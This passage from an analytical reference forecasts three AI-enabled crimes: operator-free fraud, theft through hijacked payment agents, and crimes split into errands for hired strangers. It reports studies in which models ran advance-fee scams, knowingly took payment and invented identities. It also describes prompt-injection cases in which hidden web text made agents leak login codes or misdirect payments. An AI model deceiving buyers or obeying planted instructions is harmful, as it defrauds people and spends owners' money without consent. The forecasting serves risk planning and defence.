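This section applies the whole procedure to three candidates: fraud that agents run without a human operator, theft through a hijacked agent that can spend its owner's money, and a crime split into errands for hired strangers. Each forecast is the probability that the crime will happen in 2027 or 2028, and the same rules apply to all three. The conduct must be something that would be a crime in England and Wales, under the law on 1 January 2027, if a person had done it. Evidence of it must be public by the end of 2029 in a court document, a publication by the police or a financial regulator, or a report by a company whose AI model, payment system or website the offender used. The probabilities below and their inputs are this reference's own estimates.

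### Fraud without a human operator

The question is whether AI agents will take at least £10,000 in total from at least 100 people without a person choosing the victims, writing or approving any message to them, or stepping in to collect the money. A person may still set up the system, supply the accounts and move the money afterwards. These rules exclude most gangs that use AI today. If any gang with a chatbot counted, the answer would already be "yes".

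Fraud factories show that replacing the agents with hired workers changes very little, so this is an amplified crime. Only the offender's labour has changed; the target is still a person with a bank account, and a sceptical relative or a bank that delays the payment protects against both versions of the fraud.

Agents are willing to run advance-fee scams. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) told ten current models to sell free patio furniture for a delivery fee of $70, or $35 now and $35 later, with an ordinary prompt that never used the word "scam". The same model also played the buyer, in four versions from trusting to guarded. Of 1,200 conversations, 737 (61%) ended with the buyer paying in advance, usually by the third turn. Grok refused every time. In 133 conversations the seller recognised the scam and took the money anyway, and one such seller reasoned that "I do intend to deliver".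 When guarded buyers asked for proof that the seller was a real person, several sellers invented a name or a phone number.

The payment rate can't be used to predict how human buyers would behave, because these buyers were models that had been told to want the furniture and knew they were in a simulation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on people. In one of its experiments, 2,888 people had a text conversation and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, some to professional fundraisers, and some had an unrelated chat. Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7.

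Giving a researcher's pound to a well-known charity is much easier than sending savings to a stranger. The AI's advantage might also shrink in a real fraud. In the experiments on political opinions, that advantage came mostly from the number of checkable claims the AI made, about 37 per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and only tied with debating champions who had trained against it. A fraudster posing as a lonely stranger would face the same limit, because the messages have to look like a person wrote them. But a coached debating champion is still far more persuasive than the average fraud worker. People in the study also had almost no ability to tell when their partner was making things up. The effect on donations had vanished about four and a half months later, but a fraud victim would already have paid by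 then.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a real romance fraud in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human, but one was an AI agent that made typing errors and paused before replying. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers, and the human partners persuaded 18%. The sample was tiny, and the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced fraudsters. Installing the app also cost the volunteers nothing.

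Criminals' actual use of AI is less dramatic. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in fraud compounds, from trafficked workers to managers. In one compound, 87% of the staff did the early messaging that AI could take over. All 34 people interviewed since mid-2024 mentioned using AI daily, mostly to translate and polish replies, but nobody reported a fraud that AI ran from start to finish. Senior staff still took over when it was time for the victim to pay. Eric Huber of TD Bank similarly said in August 2026 that the tools "help some poor person do the scamming", according to SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026). Investment fraud made up the largest share of the AI-linked reports to the City of London Police, and victims commonly mentioned fake videos of celebrities.

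*Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar. There he used AI software to approach some 50,000 people in a month, while supervisors walked between the desks with electric batons. If the compound spent $500 a month to house and guard him, each approach cost one cent, compared with about 1.5 cents for each of Squire's conversations. This may be why insiders told Gressel and colleagues that forced labour was still cheaper than AI.

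The profit threshold leads to a similar conclusion for gangs that pay wages. In the table, a worker spends ten minutes on each conversation and earns $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage in 2023. The last column adds the cost of social media accounts. Gressel and colleagues report that fraudsters pay $70–100 for a profile with identity documents. The table assumes that each account costs $85 and that the website closes it after 50 conversations.

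| Who talks to the buyer | Cost of the conversation | Buyers who must pay $35 to break even | The same, with the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $0.015 | 1 in about 2,300 | 1 in 20 |
| Paid worker | $0.91 | 1 in 38 | 1 in 13 |

The agent is 60 times cheaper than a person if we count only the conversation, but only about 1.5 times cheaper if we include the account, which costs the same for both. Agents therefore make this fraud newly profitable only if between one buyer in 20 and one in 13 pays. A website that closes fraudulent accounts sooner may do more to stop the fraud than an AI company that raises its prices.

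Frauds that need research on each victim change more. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent personalised emails to volunteers. About 54% clicked the link, whether AI or an expert had written the message. Heiding and colleagues assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a theft and that a theft brings in $136, so the expected gain per email is 0.54 × 0.0235 × $136, or about $1.72. An expert's half hour costs $2.75 at the Russian wage, so the expert loses about a dollar per email. The AI email costs about 14 cents and makes $1.58. Both results are too favourable because they leave out the work of turning a click into money. Even so, they suggest that AI makes it profitable to research people whom it didn't pay to research before.

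Most stolen money comes from much larger frauds. Victims lost about £25,000 on average in the 34,673 reports of investment fraud that the City of London Police counted in 2025. When a victim loses that much, a gang saves relatively little by replacing the person who writes the messages with an agent, and a mistake at the last step could lose it a large sum. Agents will probably first work alone on frauds involving small sums, which victims are less likely to report.

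The probability comes from four conditions, each of which assumes the ones above it.

| Condition | Probability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can find people, persuade them and ask for payment | 0.98 | Each part has worked in tests |
| Offenders can get agents that will do it | 0.98 | Eight of Squire's ten models played the seller nearly every time |
| Some offender finds it worth leaving people out | 0.90 | Small frauds pay, and police can't raid a compound that doesn't exist |
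| Nobody stops the fraud before its 100th victim | 0.90 | Most victims of fraud never report it |

The product is 78%. Ten of the 15 amplified crimes on the UCL list happened at least once in about seven years, which implies only a 27% chance within two years. The higher figure is reasonable here because the offender doesn't need to invent anything, and one worker with good software can already do most of what the crime requires.

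The chance of a "yes" is much lower, because a document has to establish that nobody approved the messages. Victims can't know this, and outside observers may not either, because several of Squire's most willing sellers were models that anyone can download and run unobserved. The answer is also "no" if a gang keeps one employee to press "send". With a 40% chance of a suitable document, the forecast is 31%.

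If a police raid finds servers and bank cards but no chat staff, or a developer reports a small fraud with no operator, that would show that investigators can prove a fraud ran with no one operating it. The chance of a suitable document might then rise to 70%, and the forecast to 54%.

### Theft through a hijacked agent

The question is whether text planted by an outsider will cause AI agents to pay out at least £10,000 in total from the bank, card or payment-app accounts of at least 100 owners. The text must be hidden from human readers or addressed to software. Tests and games in which the owner invites attacks don't count.

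These exclusions matter because cryptocurrency enthusiasts gave agents money early, with few safeguards. In November 2024 a public game challenged players to talk an agent out of about $47,000. The agent refused 481 times before a player convinced it that its payment function was for receiving money. In March 2025 a thief got into the control panel of a cryptocurrency bot and made it send him about $100,000. The game's owner had invited the attempts, and the thief used ordinary hacking, so neither case shows much about a shopper whose agent holds a debit card.

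The best substitute for the shopper's agent is a human assistant with the same card. A thief could rob her, but he would have to be there in person, he would get only one card, and she might remember his face. Criminals make much more money by tricking people in her position. Business email fraud cost Americans $3 billion in 2025, according to IC3, the FBI's complaint centre. An agent that pays a convincing fake invoice is falling for the same trick, and the firm can protect itself in the same way, by phoning the supplier to check.

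Theft through hidden instructions, by contrast, is a new opportunity because the target has changed. A human assistant who found a line on a recipe page telling her to send £40 to a stranger would ignore it, but an AI agent might obey it. Thousands of shoppers may use copies of one model, so a line that works on one copy will probably work on many, which is less likely with human assistants because they differ from one another. The developer can also fix every copy at once, which no employer can do with assistants.

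Tests in 2025 confirmed the weakness. Researchers at the browser company Brave hid instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, to summarise the page, the agent looked up the user's email address and a login code and posted both as a reply. In a simulated market that Microsoft ran, several models sent every payment to sellers who had planted instructions, while one of Anthropic's models resisted every attack. In August, Anthropic reported that planted text had hijacked its own browser agent in 23.6% of test attacks, and in 11.2% after it added safeguards. By November it reported about 1% for a newer model.

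Owners can still lose money at a rate of 1%, because a thief doesn't have to choose his targets. If one agent in 20 can pay a new recipient without asking its owner, one reading in 2,000 produces a payment, so 200,000 agents must read the text for 100 owners to lose money. At 23.6%, about 8,500 would be enough. A page that 200,000 agents visit usually belongs to a company that will remove the text once someone complains, so the developers' progress has made the crime much harder but hasn't ended it.

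The owner's instructions also matter. In Squire's experiment, AI buyers with three relaxed sets of instructions paid the swindler in 87–92% of the conversations in which the seller played along, but buyers told to be wary of strangers paid in only 21%. The experiment tested ordinary deceit rather than hijacking, but an owner can add a cautious instruction in one sentence. It isn't a complete defence, since the wary buyers paid every time Kimi, one of the models, made up a phone number.

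Training agents to resist hijacking also has a drawback, because an agent that distrusts any text that tries to change its mind will distrust a bank's fraud alert too. One model, Muse, sometimes broke off its sales pitch to warn the buyer about the scam. In 35 conversations the buyer, played by the same model, treated such a warning as a possible hijacking attempt, and some buyers ignored it and paid.

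Banks may not reimburse the owner for the agent's mistakes. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) explains that scam payments are hard to detect when victims make them themselves, because the password and the device are the right ones. A hijacked agent's payment would look just as normal. The paper also cites an American Senate investigation of Zelle, a payment app, which found that the three largest banks that own it reimbursed such victims 12% of the time in 2023, compared with 38% for victims of unauthorised payments. It isn't clear which group a hijacked agent's owner would belong to, since he authorised the agent but not the payment.

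Four conditions must again hold: enough agents must be able to pay new recipients without asking (0.85), planted text must still work often enough (0.9), thieves must be able to keep the money (0.7), and the attack must reach 100 owners before anyone stops it (0.65). These probabilities multiply to 35%, the same as the base rate for a new crime happening at least once within two years. The match is partly luck, since none of the four inputs is accurate to within ten points. Another reason for caution is that Hughes and colleagues found hardly anyone on criminal forums describing attacks on companies' AI systems.

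If the crime happens, it will probably be documented, because owners notice missing money and the agent's log records what it read just before it paid. With an 80% chance of documentation, the forecast is 28%.

This forecast depends most on whether the large payment companies let agents pay strangers small sums without approval. If they do, the first condition becomes certain and the last might rise to 0.8, which takes the forecast to 40%. If they instead require the owner's approval for every new recipient, the first condition might fall to 0.3 and the forecast to 10%. The companies publish such rules in advance, so a forecaster can learn the decision before it takes effect.

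### A crime split into errands

Krook argues that agents can commit physical crimes by hiring people, including crimes that nobody ordered. He imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent hires freelancers to register a company and organise meetings, and a few weeks later the user finds that he owns a pyramid scheme. In law, the freelancers may be innocent agents.

The forecast is about whether an AI agent will hire at least three people to do different errands for the same theft, arson, or act of smuggling or violence, when none of them knows the plan and no person chose or instructed them. At least one errand must take place in the physical world.

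RentAHuman, a site where agents can hire people, shows that the labour supply exists. It claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups within weeks of its launch, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 jobs publicly visible on the site on 20 February 2026. Programs had posted 99 of them, although a person may have been behind some of those. The median job paid $25 and attracted 29 applications. Some jobs were plainly improper, such as opening accounts in bulk or standing in for someone else's identity. The site labelled 300 of the 303 employers "human", including all 99 that used a program, so workers could not know who had hired them.

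Workers seem to have completed few of the errands. The site marked 37 jobs as complete but recorded no worker for 35 of them. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for one job, but the employer never accepted his application or paid him. Mehta and Deshkumar found no case of a hijacked agent hiring people and call that threat theoretical.

Human organisers have used unwitting helpers for much longer. In 2008 a man who planned to rob an armoured van in Monroe, Washington, advertised on Craigslist for road workers and told them to turn up in a particular outfit. About a dozen men stood near the bank dressed like the robber, who escaped down a creek on an inner tube. Police caught him partly because a homeless man had seen him rehearsing. In 2017 Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, died after two women smeared a nerve agent on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport.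 The women said that men had paid them to play pranks for a video show. Prosecutors dropped the murder charges against both, though one pleaded guilty to a lesser offence.

In the most common version, fraudsters advertise work-from-home jobs that consist of receiving parcels and forwarding them. The parcels contain goods bought with stolen cards, and the employer usually disappears before the first payday. One 2015 estimate put this trade at about $1.8 billion a year.

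One person with a job advert can do everything the question describes, so under the replacement test the crime is amplified rather than newly possible. The element that changed is the organiser, who is now cheap and never has to show a face. The old protection still applies, since any of the workers can go to the police.

Splitting a crime into errands also makes it more likely to fail. If each errand has an 80% chance of getting done properly, five errands all succeed 33% of the time and ten succeed 11% of the time. RentAHuman's record suggests that the real chance is below 80%. An agent could hire two people for each errand, since managing ten people instead of five takes software very little extra effort. That would raise the chance for five errands to about 82%. This is the best argument that agents add something, although the organiser then has ten witnesses.

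Website operators can screen out only some of these adverts. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple rules that flagged 52 of the 303 jobs with one mistake. Such rules catch adverts that look improper, but an advert seeking someone to rent a van looks ordinary.

Agents can almost certainly hire people and send them instructions (0.95). It is much less likely that an offender will use one instead of writing the adverts himself (0.3), and the errands must also combine into the crime (0.5). Multiplying these gives 14%, about half the 27% base rate for amplified crimes. The UCL delegates also rated attacks with driverless cars as easy, but these didn't happen because an ordinary truck was simpler. Detectives would probably find the workers and their messages, but might not establish that an agent sent the messages. The 60% chance of a suitable document lowers the forecast to 9%. If parcel-forwarding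 counted, the chance of the crime would be above 50%, because recruiting people for identical errands mostly involves answering messages.

A conviction in which prosecutors prove that an agent instructed even one unwitting helper would justify raising the forecast. It would suggest that offenders see an advantage in using agents this way, and raising the probability of that condition to 0.6 would bring the forecast to 17%. Another posting like the one from the man who wanted a cold Pepsi in Barcelona should not change the forecast.

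### How the verdicts compare

The table includes a rough estimate of how much of each crime would remain if offenders had to use the best substitute for an agent.

| Crime | Verdict | Share that would remain without agents | Chance that it happens | Chance of a "yes" | Step that decided the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud without an operator | Amplified | 85% | 78% | 31% | Resolution criteria |
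| Theft through a hijacked agent | New | 5% | 35% | 28% | Conditions, above all payment without approval |
| A crime split into errands | Amplified | 95% | 14% | 9% | Replacement test |

The fraud forecast depends more on the rules for proof than on what agents can do. Making all four conditions certain would raise the chance of a "yes" from 31% to 40%, while doubling the chance of a suitable document would raise it to 62%. For hijacking, the payment rules alone can move the forecast from 10% to 40%. The errands forecast was nearly settled by a 2008 case in which a man did most of the crime with a Craigslist advert, because people have little reason to switch to an agent for a crime they can already organise cheaply.

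The "yes" figures for fraud and hijacking are almost the same, but a bank should plan for the two crimes differently. Fraud without an operator is more than twice as likely to happen, and the bank's existing checks on unusual payments will work about as well against it as against fraud by people. Those checks may not detect a hijacked agent at all. A bank with money for one new safeguard might therefore sensibly spend it on protecting against hijacking, even though hijacking is less likely.
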